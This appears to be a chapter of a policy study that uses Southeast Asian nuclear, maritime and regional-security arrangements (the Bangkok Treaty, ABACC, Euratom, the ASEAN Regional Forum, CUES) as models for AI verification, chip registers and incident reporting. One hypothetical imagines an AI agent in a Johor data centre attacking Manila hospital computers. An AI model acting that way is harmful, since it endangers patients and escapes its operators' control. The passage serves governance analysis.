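Ten Southeast Asian governments signed the Treaty of Bangkok in December 1995. As of September 2026, none of the five nuclear-weapon states had signed its protocol.

ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* gives several reasons for the nuclear powers' concerns about the zone. The zone includes members' continental shelves and their exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and in which a state controls the resources but others may sail. States dispute the boundaries of these areas in the South China Sea. The nuclear powers also fear restrictions on the passage of nuclear-powered ships.

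The assurance is broader than Tlatelolco's. A signatory would promise not to use nuclear weapons against the members or anywhere in the zone, according to NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear Weapon Free Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)*. ASEAN's account confirms that this covers firing from the zone at targets outside it. If the United States signed, for example, an American submarine in those waters could not launch a missile at China. The protocol belongs to a regional treaty, but this commitment would affect the nuclear balance between the two powers.

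China bases missile submarines on Hainan, and a strict reading would restrict them too. But China claims most of the South China Sea, so it could argue that the submarines were patrolling outside the zone. It also has a policy of never using nuclear weapons first, so it gives up little by making promises of this kind. Both points may help explain why China has been the keenest of the five.

The five nuclear-weapon states came close to signing the protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty in 2012. According to the United States' *Advancing Regional Security*, ASEAN postponed the signing after some of them announced that they would attach statements, including reservations. ASEAN had wanted all five to sign together, but in July 2023 it agreed to explore letting any of them sign alone if that state first promised in writing to add no reservations.

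China told the UN in 2025 that it was willing to be the first to sign the protocol to Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty. That July, Malaysia's foreign minister said China would sign without reservation once the documents were ready, according to TRT World's *China to sign treaty on Southeast Asia nuclear weapons free zone*. Malaysian state media reported that Russia had also agreed to sign, but ASEAN's account from that year lists Russia's reservations among the obstacles. It also lists those of Britain and France, which told the UN that they wanted to keep talking with a view to signing.

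The United States was reportedly reviewing the treaty in 2025. The Diplomat's *Can the Southeast Asia Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Bring China and the US Together* (2025) described a rare chance for the three largest nuclear powers to converge. But the US paper defends accompanying statements as normal international practice and would limit the assurance to states that keep their non-proliferation obligations. Washington seems unlikely to satisfy ASEAN if it attaches that condition.

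ASEAN's leaders repeated their offer in May 2026, according to The Philippine Herald's *Leaders Call For ‘Safe, Secure’ Use Of Nuclear Energy In Southeast Asian*. In July the Chinese, American and Russian foreign ministers were all in Manila for ASEAN's annual meetings. *ASEAN meetings in Manila demonstrate consensus-building capacity amid geopolitical uncertainty* (Gokce, 2026) lists a joint communiqué and several other results, but no signature. Malaysia's foreign minister had said a year earlier that China would sign.

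Latin American governments accepted conditional promises from the five nuclear powers and have complained about the conditions ever since. ASEAN has received no promises because it has held out for unconditional ones. The Latin American result seems better, because the five powers have at least made a legal commitment that others can hold them to. ASEAN could fairly reply that a power has not promised much if it decides when the promise applies.

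### The arsenals stay outside

Even an unconditional protocol would not limit the size of the nuclear powers' arsenals. The Soviet stockpile roughly tripled between 1967, when the Treaty of Tlatelolco opened for signature, and 1979, when Moscow ratified Protocol II. This growth did not violate the protocol, which restricts only how nuclear powers act toward Latin America. No regional body inspects the nuclear powers' warheads. American and Russian inspectors used to check some of each other's weapons under bilateral treaties, the last of which expired in February 2026.

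The members of a zone give up nuclear weapons completely and admit IAEA inspectors, while the outside powers mostly promise not to do things they had little intention of doing. The US government still judges zones by seven criteria from the Nixon administration. They include adequate verification and an effective ban on members having nuclear explosives. A zone also must not disturb existing security arrangements to the detriment of regional or international security, or restrict navigation on the high seas. A zone that meets these criteria suits a great power because it limits other countries and leaves the power's own fleet free to move.

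### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil both built uranium enrichment plants in the 1980s outside international inspection, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. Their presidents visited each other's once-secret plants in 1987 and 1988. In 1991 the two countries, both under elected governments, agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and founded the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro.

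ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. It has a permanent staff of about 20 and draws on a pool of several dozen specialists, who otherwise work for the two countries' nuclear institutions. They carry out roughly 100 inspections a year. The two governments equally share the annual cost of a few million dollars. An Argentine and a Brazilian take turns in the top post.

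Under a four-party agreement, the IAEA inspects the same sites as ABACC and must reach its own conclusions, but the two agencies coordinate their visits and share equipment. ABACC reports to OPANAL twice a year, and Brazil says these reports serve as Brazil and Argentina's statements of compliance with the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant in Resende, because it wanted to protect their design. Under a compromise, panels hid much of the machinery, but inspectors could still measure the uranium entering and leaving, take samples and visit at short notice. They had less access than they wanted, but enough for their main task of checking whether the plant was making only reactor fuel.

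### Euratom

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) is older and has much stronger powers. Its founding treaty took effect in 1958, and the European Commission runs its inspectorate from Luxembourg. More than a hundred inspectors carry out around a thousand inspections a year. The EU budget covers their salaries plus roughly 20 million euros a year for equipment and operations. The inspectors are EU officials and do not represent their home governments, so Euratom has no equivalent of ABACC's exchange between rivals.

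Companies have to report their nuclear material directly to the European Commission, and its inspectors have the right to access sites, records and staff at any time. If a company refuses access, the Commission can seek an order from the EU's Court of Justice, or issue one itself in an emergency. It can also impose penalties. In 1990 it put a fuel factory in Lingen, Germany, under partial outside administration for four months because the factory had failed to account properly for nuclear material.

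Euratom already had inspectors when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required Euratom members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspectors as well. Those members did not want to duplicate the work, while other countries worried that Europe would be inspecting itself. Under an agreement signed in 1973, Euratom does its own inspections and the IAEA verifies the findings, partly by taking its own measurements. Since 1992 the two have shared more equipment and made more joint visits.

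Euratom also inspects civil sites in France, a nuclear-armed state, including the reprocessing plant at La Hague. It inspected British plants too until Britain left Euratom. The Euratom treaty excludes material meant for defence, so the inspectors have no access to the French arsenal. France has accepted international inspection of its civil nuclear industry on that condition for more than 60 years.

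### A promise not to attack data centres

Outside powers might make a promise about AI modelled on the Tlatelolco protocols. Southeast Asian states could ask the United States and China not to use AI to attack data centres in the region, for example with software agents that find and exploit security holes without human direction. In return, the host states might agree not to host training runs above a certain size. The two powers would give up very little, which makes the idea fairly realistic but also limits its value.

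Unlike a nuclear strike, a cyberattack on a data centre can be mistaken for an equipment failure or the work of criminals. The victim might also be unable to tell whether the attacker had used AI, so banning all such attacks would be simpler than banning only those that use AI. Governments would still have to decide whether stealing a model counts as an attack. In 2015, a UN expert group that included American, Chinese and Russian members agreed that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure with cyberattacks. US officials have since accused China of planting malicious software in American utilities, so another voluntary promise might not change much.

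The powers would presumably want exceptions too. An American declaration modelled on the one from 1971 might withdraw protection from any data centre that served China's armed forces. American and Chinese companies own many of the region's large data centres, and some of them have military customers, so the exception could remove protection from much of what the promise was meant to cover.

India and Pakistan offer a closer precedent. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of those installations every January since 1992, through several military crises. Neither country inspects the other's sites. A similar agreement on data centres would need a list of protected sites, which an inspectorate would also request first.

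### Inspectors for declared computing sites

ABACC may be a better model than Euratom for the United States and China, because its two members have roughly equal standing and each sends its own experts into the other's plants. Its neutrality comes from that balance, so neither government has to rely on the good faith of officials from third countries. Euratom's neutrality depends on a court and a commission with authority over companies, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept.

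Nuclear inspectors take the opening stock of material, add what arrived, subtract what left and measure whether the rest is there. Chips would be easier to account for than uranium, since they have serial numbers and don't collect in pipes. It is harder to find out what the chips are being used for. Enrichment plants present a similar problem, because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The compromise at Brazil's Resende enrichment plant suggests that inspectors can sometimes deal with this by measuring what enters and leaves while the owner keeps the machinery hidden.

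Nuclear inspectorates are only a partial model for inspecting AI. Enriching uranium beyond the declared level leaves particles that inspectors may find months later with a cotton swab, but a training run leaves no such residue once the operator has deleted the files and logs. Data centre inspectors would therefore need either instruments that record activity as it happens or very frequent visits.

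The IAEA decides how often to inspect partly by how quickly a state could turn diverted material into a weapon, which is about a month for the most sensitive kinds. For an AI training run of 100 days, monthly visits seem a reasonable minimum. An inspectorate with 100 declared sites would then make 1,200 visits a year. That is slightly more than Euratom's workload and about 12 times ABACC's, so a staff of 20 would be far too small. The inspectorate would also have no equivalent of the IAEA to check its conclusions.

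Both powers would probably insist on a defence exemption like Euratom's. France's military and civil nuclear sites are separate enough for that exemption to work tolerably well. But AI companies can serve the armed forces and the public from the same building, so a government could exempt a training run from inspection by declaring it military, and the exempted runs are likely to be the ones that worry the other side most.

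Argentina and Brazil had largely concluded that they did not need nuclear weapons before they let each other's inspectors in, whereas the United States and China have not concluded the same about AI.

Third countries might find an inspectorate more useful. In 1958 the United States agreed to supply Euratom with nuclear fuel and largely accepted Euratom's inspections in place of its own. Gulf or Southeast Asian governments that want American chips could make a similar offer, with a regional body counting the chips and reporting to Washington. These governments might find this less intrusive than visits by American officials, and they could send China the same reports. The United States would learn whether the chips were still where the buyers said they were. But the inspections would cover only the countries that bought the chips, so neither the United States nor China would have to open its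 own data centres to inspectors.

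## The ASEAN Regional Forum and the ASEAN defence ministers' meetings

Southeast Asian governments already host three forums where they could propose an idea, such as regional chip inspections, to the United States, China and Russia together. Foreign ministers meet in the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF), defence ministers in the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting-Plus (ADMM-Plus), and presidents and prime ministers in the East Asia Summit.

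| | ARF | ADMM-Plus | East Asia Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First meeting | 1994 | 2010 | 2005 |
| Participants in 2026 | 27 | 19 | 19 |
| United States, China and Russia | All since 1994 | All since 2010 | China since 2005, the others since 2011 |
| Staff | A unit in the ASEAN Secretariat | None of its own | A unit in the ASEAN Secretariat |

The ADMM-Plus and the East Asia Summit have the same members: ASEAN's eleven states plus Australia, China, India, Japan, New Zealand, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The ARF also includes Canada, the European Union, North Korea, Pakistan and several others. VietnamPlus reported that ASEAN agreed in July 2026 to admit Britain to the forum.

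The country that chairs ASEAN also chairs all three bodies. The Philippines did so in 2026, and Singapore takes over in 2027. Outside powers can co-chair working-level meetings only with an ASEAN member. All three bodies decide by consensus. If the United States and China wanted the ARF to adopt an AI measure, they would need an ASEAN co-sponsor and then the consent of every other participant, including North Korea and Myanmar.

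Few people work for these bodies full time. The ARF's unit in Jakarta has difficulty even keeping the forum's records. Officials who met in Kuala Lumpur in May 2025 noted that many workshops had never filed a final report, so the unit could not tell which of the forum's commitments those workshops had carried out (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2025). The unit would need much more staff and authority to run a register of AI chips.

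### The three stages of 1995

In a 1995 concept paper, ASEAN planned for the ARF to develop in three stages, starting with confidence-building measures, moving on to preventive diplomacy and ending with mechanisms for resolving conflicts. The term "preventive diplomacy" came from a 1992 UN report. *Diplomacy to Prevent What?* (2015) recounts that the UN defined it partly as "action to prevent disputes from arising between parties".

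Within months, China and other cautious participants insisted on changing the third stage to "elaboration of approaches to conflicts" before ministers adopted the plan that August. *Does the ARF Build Confidence?* (2015) calls the new wording meaningless.

In the second stage, according to the concept paper, participants were unlikely to accept mechanisms they saw as "intrusive and/or autonomous" without a high degree of confidence in each other. The ASEAN Regional Forum's (2001) principles of preventive diplomacy also make the later steps depend on a high degree of trust. But states want such mechanisms mainly because they distrust each other, so if they have to trust each other first, they may never start. Under the Stockholm Document, however, NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed to inspections while they were still enemies, and the inspections gave each side some evidence about the other,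 so they had to rely less on trust.

China had particular reason for caution because many of the disputes a regional mediator might take up involve it, including those over Taiwan and the South China Sea, and it has preferred to deal with smaller claimants one at a time. Several ASEAN members also had insurgencies or border disputes that they did not want their neighbours to discuss, and ASEAN has a strong norm against interfering in members' affairs. Under the concept paper, the forum was to move at "a pace comfortable to all participants", so any of them could slow it down.

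Progress can be slow. A list attached to the 1995 paper suggested exploring a regional risk reduction centre that could serve as a database for exchanging information. In May 2025, ARF officials listed establishing such a centre as one of three unimplemented items in their preventive diplomacy work plan. They had also held no preventive diplomacy activities that year. The United States had withdrawn a planned workshop on preventive diplomacy and climate change because its new administration had changed policy.

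Pacific Forum (2019), a research institute in Hawaii, judges the ARF a success by most standards because it has helped its varied members build confidence, but finds that it falls far short of the 1995 plan. That fits the officials' own figures from 2025, which list 56 of the 107 action lines in the forum's 2020–2025 plan as implemented. These included all ten on cybersecurity, but only five of the 13 on non-proliferation and disarmament and three of the 22 on strengthening the ARF as an institution. By July 2026 ministers were crediting the 2020–2025 plan with a high completion rate, according to VietnamPlus. They may have had newer figures, but the officials had also complained that many of the action lines were too vague to assess.

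### Little asked, little agreed

In April 2024, more than two years after Russia invaded Ukraine, a Russian foreign ministry official co-chaired an ARF meeting on cybersecurity in Moscow. Only six countries attended in person, but the United States, the European Union and most of the forum's other participants joined by video, and only six stayed away altogether (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2025). Probably few other security meetings in Moscow that year had similar attendance.

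The meeting is good evidence for the ARF's design. Rivals attend because attendance requires almost nothing of them, and they would probably stay away from a body that could inspect or embarrass them. The ASEAN Regional Forum (2013) also credits its gradual approach with making it acceptable to everyone. The ADMM-Plus has done somewhat more under similar rules. It runs working groups in practical fields such as military medicine and disaster relief, and in 2016 American and Chinese forces joined the same 18-country exercise off Brunei and Singapore. Officers who have worked together on a search-and-rescue drill may find it easier to talk in a crisis, though this is hard to test.

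The same Moscow meeting is also the best evidence against the design. Participants considered three proposals, each only to hold a workshop or seminar, and approved none that day. Australia and three ASEAN members wanted a workshop on a survey that would let states assess how well they follow the UN's voluntary rules for cyberspace, but Russia objected that it stretched the meaning of those rules. Russia wanted a workshop on investigating cybercrime, which a few participants thought belonged elsewhere. China proposed a seminar on online scams, a problem in nearly every country in the region, and several participants asked it to define "scam". A year later, China's seminar had co-chairs but no date, and Russia was still seeking approval for its workshop.

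Defenders of the forum can answer that it keeps governments talking until political relations improve. The Stockholm talks did that too, but their negotiators also had a text on inspections ready when Soviet policy changed. The ARF has no such draft on any subject. If relations between the United States and China suddenly improved, the forum could offer them contacts and a scheduled meeting, but they would have to write the agreement themselves.

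### Whom to call about an incident

The ARF's list of cybersecurity contacts is the closest the region has to a system for AI incident notices. It is meant to stop governments from misreading a computer failure or an attack. Australia and Malaysia tested the idea at a workshop in 2014 and proposed a directory in 2018. Participants then discussed details that matter in a crisis, such as how many contacts each country should name. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *Co-Chairs’ Summary Report of the 1st ARF ISM on ICTs Security* (2019) records that some wanted one per country, while the proposal had four (diplomatic, technical, national security and law enforcement). In the end, each state could choose.

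About half the participants had named contacts by 2020, and 20 had done so by 2024. The directory is a list of these contacts that officials update and circulate at meetings, and only participants can see it. Under the procedure Pleil describes, a government that suspects an incident calls or emails the relevant contact, gives what details it has and says how urgent the matter is. The other side should answer at once or say when it will. It decides what to disclose, and no rule requires it to disclose anything.

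A second measure, proposed by Singapore and the EU, deals with attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids. A state that suspects another participant was involved in an attack can notify that participant without assigning blame. The other state should acknowledge the message, ideally within 48 hours, and the two can then arrange consultations, with a mediator if they choose. Pleil found no record of anyone using this mechanism.

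The only public evidence that the directory has been used comes from tests. Australia and Malaysia periodically message the contacts to see who replies, and by the April 2024 meeting they had reported that the working-level contacts were in good order. They planned to test the senior officials next, and in 2025 they proposed an online simulation. Governments might have used the directory in real incidents without disclosing it, so the absence of known cases proves little. But cyber operations between participants are not rare, and if the directory had become the normal way to raise them, diplomats would probably have mentioned this at one of the many meetings where they praise it.

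An AI version would need faster responses and a wider set of contacts. Suppose an AI agent running in a data centre in southern Malaysia starts attacking hospital computers in Manila. An American company developed the model, and a Chinese company is renting the chips. Philippine officials would need someone in Malaysia who could find the operator and order it to stop the program. They would have to reach that person within minutes, so an acknowledgement within 48 hours would be useless. They would also want to know which model is involved, who can shut it down and whether copies are running elsewhere. A diplomat on night duty could not answer these questions, so the list would have to include the large data centre operators and AI developers, or an agency able to reach them at any hour.

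In the example, a regional list could also include the country with the hospital and the country with the data centre, which the incident channel between the United States and China leaves out. Governments could add an AI contact to the existing directory fairly cheaply. Tests would show whether anyone answers, but not whether governments report every incident.

Southeast Asian states might prefer to cooperate on cybersecurity without the outside powers. ASEAN's computer emergency teams have met regularly since 2020 to share information about threats, and Singapore is paying for a permanent regional team. Pleil concludes that these countries trust ASEAN more than the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) on cybersecurity, and finds that geopolitical tensions and ideological differences have blocked many ARF workshops.

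### What the AI texts commit anyone to

The most specific regional text on military AI comes from the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM), which includes no outside powers. The newer ADMM-Plus adds eight partners. The ADMM's three-page statement of February 2025 (ASEAN, 2025) affirms responsible and accountable use of AI and human control over the use of force, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted joint statement on cooperation*. *AI in Defence* (Abdul Rahman, 2025) quotes two operative passages, in which the ministers call for developing "collective AI knowledge and capacity" through existing cyber bodies and encourage the ADMM-Plus working groups "to incorporate AI into their works and discussions, where appropriate".

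The statement is a political commitment by the ten countries that then belonged to ASEAN. It does not require any of them to show another member how its soldiers control an AI system. The United States and China have not accepted the statement. Both take part in the working groups it mentions, but it only encourages discussion in those groups.

In August 2025, defence institutes from nine ASEAN countries met in Thailand to discuss what the ministers should do next. Cambodia, which had fought Thailand along their border the month before, was not among them. NADI's *Chairman’s Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) records that one Indonesian speaker proposed a permanent working group and a code of responsible military AI. Another wanted a binding document with limits on operations. A speaker from Myanmar's armed forces observed that ASEAN's habits of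 consensus and non-interference preserve unity but can cause delays. These researchers and officers were giving advice, which did not commit their governments.

Abdul Rahman's suggestions are smaller and seem more practical. He would include AI in the ADMM-Plus exercises and use the lessons to develop confidence-building measures, such as advance notice when a country sends drones close to a maritime border and a regional consensus on minimum human oversight. Neighbours could partly check compliance with the notice rule, since they can see a drone that arrives unannounced, but the oversight rule would be as hard to verify as the OSCE proposals on human control.

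ASEAN's leaders dealt with civilian AI separately. On 26 October 2025 they declared an ASEAN AI Safety Network to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* describes it as working on a "voluntary and non-binding basis". The leaders left its structure and funding for ministers to settle, with Malaysia drafting a proposal. Outside powers can collaborate with the network but are not members. If it acquired a good technical staff, it could test models offered in the region, which small countries struggle to do alone, although developers would be free to refuse.

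Defence officials discussed AI at the ARF Security Policy Conference on 15 June 2026, an annual meeting that China originally proposed. The Philippines chaired it online. The Daily Tribune reports that the chair, Ignacio Madriaga, stressed the need to address the security implications of AI and autonomous systems, but it mentions no decision about them.

Five weeks later, on 23 July, the ARF's foreign ministers adopted a ten-year plan. The year before, they had asked for a plan with concrete measures and measurable goals, according to Bernama (2025). The ASEAN Regional Forum's *ARF Manila Plan of Action (2026–2036)* (2026) opens by reaffirming a commitment to "fostering constructive dialogue and cooperation" and to "reconciling differing views to reduce the risk to security". Unlike the ADMM statement, this document has the consent of the United States, China and Russia. But under the forum's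 usual procedure, an action line in a plan produces no activity until an ASEAN member and an outside participant volunteer to run one and everyone else approves it. A government that wants to work on AI can therefore cite the plan but cannot use it to oblige others to act.

The defence ministers met in Cebu in late October 2026. The Daily Tribune's *ASEAN defense talks yield new initiatives, security agreements* reports five new initiatives, including exchanges of young officers and closer coordination between the ADMM-Plus and the ARF. The ADMM-Plus also adopted a joint statement on youth, peace and security. AI is not among the listed results, although India and the Philippines plan to hold a conference in 2027 on maritime security and emerging technologies.

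At the East Asia Summit in Manila on 17 November, the members issued a declaration calling for regional cooperation in digital technologies, AI, science and innovation, and for efforts to "promote an open, safe, secure, stable, and accessible digital environment", ETV Bharat's *India, Other EAS Nations Reaffirm Commitment To Maritime Security, Freedom Of Navigation* (2026) reports. All 19 governments are politically committed to this, but the commitment would be difficult to break, because a government could secretly build the world's largest model and still be cooperating on science and innovation.

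### Who turns up, and for whom

The United States and China use these bodies differently from year to year, most clearly at the ADMM-Plus. Their defence ministers met on its sidelines in Cambodia in 2022. In Laos in 2024, China's minister declined to meet his American counterpart, and Beijing blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. In Kuala Lumpur in 2025, Pete Hegseth met Dong Jun and soon afterwards announced that the two armed forces would set up new channels of communication. In Cebu in 2026, China sent only an attaché, so the ministers could not meet.

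Whether these meetings took place depended on the state of the bilateral relationship, and the forum's rules seem to have had no effect. When relations were good, the forum helped by bringing both ministers to the same city, so neither had to ask for a visit. A government could use such an occasion for a quiet conversation about AI, but the ten or so other ministers with an interest in the result would not necessarily hear about it and would have no text to hold the two powers to.

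Attendance at the East Asia Summit is harder to interpret because China normally sends its premier, while American presidents are expected to attend. Xi Jinping's absence from Manila in November 2026 was therefore routine, but Southeast Asian governments can infer more from Trump's. He never stayed for a full East Asia Summit in his first term either. Leaders need to attend for the summit to settle what ministers cannot.

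China and the United States also run their own programmes with ASEAN, which do not require them to negotiate with each other. In October 2024 ASEAN's leaders adopted a joint statement with China on building a digital ecosystem and, the next day, one with the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. China has an AI cooperation centre for ASEAN in the southern city of Nanning. American policy has since moved towards selling whole packages of American chips, models and software abroad. Hegseth proposed a new US–ASEAN defence framework with closer naval coordination during his visit to Cebu, according to CNA's *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit* (2026). He also held a four-way meeting there with the defence ministers of Australia, Japan and the Philippines.

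Southeast Asian governments have reasons to prefer that China and the United States run separate programmes. They can take training from China and chips from the United States, and use each offer to seek better terms from the other. A joint programme would be less generous and would take years to agree. But an AI commitment that lets the two powers check each other's compliance has to include both of them, and their separate programmes do not lead to such a commitment.

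### The data centres in Johor

Southeast Asian states have authority over the AI data centres on their territory, which the ARF does not. The largest cluster is in Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, have all announced investments worth billions of dollars in Malaysia. Chinese firms have an added reason to use data centres abroad, because American export controls keep the best chips out of China.

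In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. The company had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to train a model there and take it back to China. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law.

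The numbers help to show who could have noticed. If the servers held eight H100s each, the company had 2,400 chips. Under the assumptions in the earlier example of a capped training run, they could perform:

2,400 × (10^15 × 0.4) × 8.64 million seconds = about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days

That is a twelfth of the 10^26 cap in that example but eight times the level at which the 2025 draft agreement bans training. The servers would draw about 3.4 MW, well under the 10 MW detection limit in the open satellite study. A rented section inside a larger legal building would be even harder to spot from above. The training data came in by air, so a monitor on the network cable would have detected little of it.

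The host country could have obtained much better evidence. Its customs service could know when the servers entered. One utility, Tenaga Nasional, supplies peninsular Malaysia with electricity and meters every large site. A Johor state government committee vets new data centres, mainly for their use of water and power, and has rejected many applications. Malaysia could make a chip register and inspections conditions of approval, and require operators to record who rents more than, say, 1,000 chips and for how long. These duties would fall on companies that already need the state's permission to operate.

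Malaysia has begun to control the onward movement of AI chips. The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that Washington had asked it to track every shipment of advanced Nvidia chips. On 14 July the trade ministry announced that anyone exporting AI chips of American origin, or moving them through Malaysia, needs a strategic trade permit. A company must also notify the government at least 30 days before shipping the chips if it knows, or has reason to suspect, that somebody will misuse them. The ministry relied on a general clause in Malaysia's 2010 export law because the chips were not on the country's list of controlled goods, and said it was considering adding them. A trade agreement signed with the United States that October went further on paper, committing Malaysia to align with American export controls. It is unclear how fully Malaysia was applying either the permit rule or the agreement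 by late 2026.

The permit rule would not have stopped the engineers with the suitcases, because it covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it, and the chips they used stayed in the data centre. The Commerce Department's tighter rules of November 2026 are meant to address that gap. American officials will need evidence of who the customers are, but they have no right to collect it in Johor themselves.

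Singapore has shown that a host can investigate. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about where servers would end up. Ministers said the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips, had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and that they did not know whether that was the final destination. The case also shows the limits of a host's power to investigate, because Singapore's police had to ask another government for help once the servers had left the country.

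That is an argument for doing the checking regionally. The eleven ASEAN members could agree on common records of chips and large customers without American or Chinese consent, because neither country has a vote in ASEAN. They would still need consensus among themselves, and they compete for the investment that data centres bring. This competition partly explains Johor's boom. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of their demand for land and power, and by the time it resumed in 2022, developers had found sites in Johor. If Malaysia alone required operators to name their customers, some customers would presumably consider Thailand or Indonesia instead.

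Such a scheme would also constrain Chinese companies more than American ones. An American company that found it awkward to keep training models in Johor could move the work to Texas, but a Chinese company rents there because it cannot get the same chips at home. Beijing would probably see regional records, especially any that reached Washington, as an extension of American export controls, and it could put economic pressure on countries that trade more with China than with anyone else. ASEAN governments might soften the objection by keeping the records themselves and releasing only totals, such as the number of advanced chips in each country. Both powers could then estimate the region's computing capacity, but they could not tell from the totals which company was training what.

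## Rules for encounters at sea and the South China Sea code

Naval officers and diplomats have spent decades trying to agree on how ships should behave in the South China Sea. In 2014, the officers finished a short set of rules for chance meetings between warships, which the American and Chinese navies both accepted. Diplomats from ASEAN and China are still working on a broader code of conduct and missed their latest deadline in November 2026.

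### What the navies agreed

Navy chiefs meet every two years at the Western Pacific Naval Symposium. In 1994, New Zealand first proposed rules for encounters at sea, according to *Avoiding Incidents at Sea* (Zhou, 2014). *Managing unplanned encounters at sea* (Le Mière, 2014) records that only China rejected them at the 2012 symposium. In December 2013, an American cruiser, the USS Cowpens, had to manoeuvre to avoid a Chinese navy ship. Four months later, in the Chinese port of Qingdao, all 21 symposium members adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES).

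The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES) is mostly about communication. According to an unofficial bilingual copy, *洋上での不慮の遭遇をした場合の行動基準(CUES) v1.0* (2019), a captain who unexpectedly meets a foreign naval ship should call it on an agreed radio channel, in English unless both sides prefer another language, and give the ship's name and nationality. A captain who doesn't know the other ship's name calls an "unknown station" and adds that ship's position, course and speed so that its crew know they are being addressed. The code also includes a vocabulary of standard signals for manoeuvres.

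Captains should keep a safe distance, but the code doesn't specify one. They have to judge it from the visibility, the traffic, how well both ships handle, the crew's training and how well they understand the other captain's intentions. They should generally avoid aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radar at the other ship, shining lights into its bridge, or using lasers that could hurt people or damage equipment.

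CUES is not legally binding. A captain may tell the other side where the ship is heading but doesn't have to, and the symposium does not settle disputes. A US Pacific Fleet official conceded in Naval Technology's *Pacific navies agree to adopt CUES to prevent conflicts* that "if you're intent on causing trouble, you're going to cause trouble".

### Who and where it leaves out

CUES applies to warships, submarines and support vessels that armed forces own or control. It does not cover coast guards or China's maritime militia, which consists largely of fishing boats working under state direction. Yet *Code for unplanned encounters at sea and its practical limitations* notes that most incidents in the East and South China Seas involve civilian law-enforcement vessels and aircraft.

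*Chinese ship shoots water cannon at Philippine vessel with CNN crew* (Watson, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. On 24 July 2026, Philippine government boats were taking fuel to fishermen near Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China controls and the Philippines also claims. Fifteen Chinese coast guard and militia vessels met them. The Chinese ships fired water cannon, and the Philippine coast guard said one came within seven metres. CUES did not apply to the confrontation, but the Chinese crews were already bound by a rule against nearly ramming other vessels, because the much older international collision regulations are a treaty and cover every kind of ship.

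Several governments have tried to extend CUES to coast guards. Koh (2023), in *Confidence and Security Building Measures in Southeast Asia's Maritime Domain*, lists an American proposal of August 2015 to include China's coast guard and a Singaporean one of March 2016 to include the region's coast guards. Barack Obama and Xi Jinping also committed themselves in 2015 to developing norms for coast guards, but six years later there were none. According to Koh, this is because coast guards operate under domestic law and governments don't want to subject them to rules made with other countries. China has a further difficulty because its coast guard exists partly to enforce its claims. A Chinese captain who kept clear of a Philippine patrol boat at Scarborough Shoal might seem to accept that the boat had a right to be there.

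Governments also disagree about where CUES applies. The 2014 text does not mention territorial seas, the belt of up to 12 nautical miles in which a coastal state has sovereignty. Le Mière says the code covers encounters beyond those waters. A Pentagon spokesman quoted by Marine Link in 2015 said it applied "regardless of any territorial claims". The disagreement matters around reefs where China claims a territorial sea and the United States sends warships to contest the claim.

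Even the word "unplanned" is open to dispute, because a navy that sends ships to follow another vessel can hardly call the meeting unexpected. In October 2026, Chinese naval forces followed the USS Charleston near Sabina Shoal, which China said the ship had approached without permission (Moise 2026, *China trimite nave să urmărească un vas militar american*).

### From the symposium to a bilateral agreement

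Seven months after the Qingdao meeting, the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on safe encounters at sea and in the air. The preamble to the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (Department of Defense, 2014) mentions that both navies had helped to develop CUES, and the annex on ships reuses many of the code's provisions.

U.S. Pacific Command reported that China had long refused such an agreement because it implied that China and the United States were adversaries, as the United States and the Soviet Union had been. That changed over the previous year, as both sides recognised that they could not reconcile their readings of maritime law, but neither wanted an accident to wreck the relationship. In August 2014 a Chinese fighter made a dangerously close pass at an American patrol aircraft, which gave both sides a reason to hurry. *When Eagle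 Meets Dragon* describes eight weeks of negotiation, including five week-long meetings between officers.

Eight weeks is quick for a subject the symposium had worked on for up to twenty years. The officers had a text on ships that both navies had already accepted, which must have saved time. The text's origin among 21 navies may also have helped, because China could adopt it as regional good practice without appearing to copy a Cold War agreement between enemies.

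In September 2015 the two ministries added an annex on encounters between aircraft, as the memorandum allowed by mutual consent (Department of Defense, *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior*, 2015). According to The Himalayan Times' *China, US stress good manners in avoiding aerial incidents*, pilots should keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and avoid "uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures".

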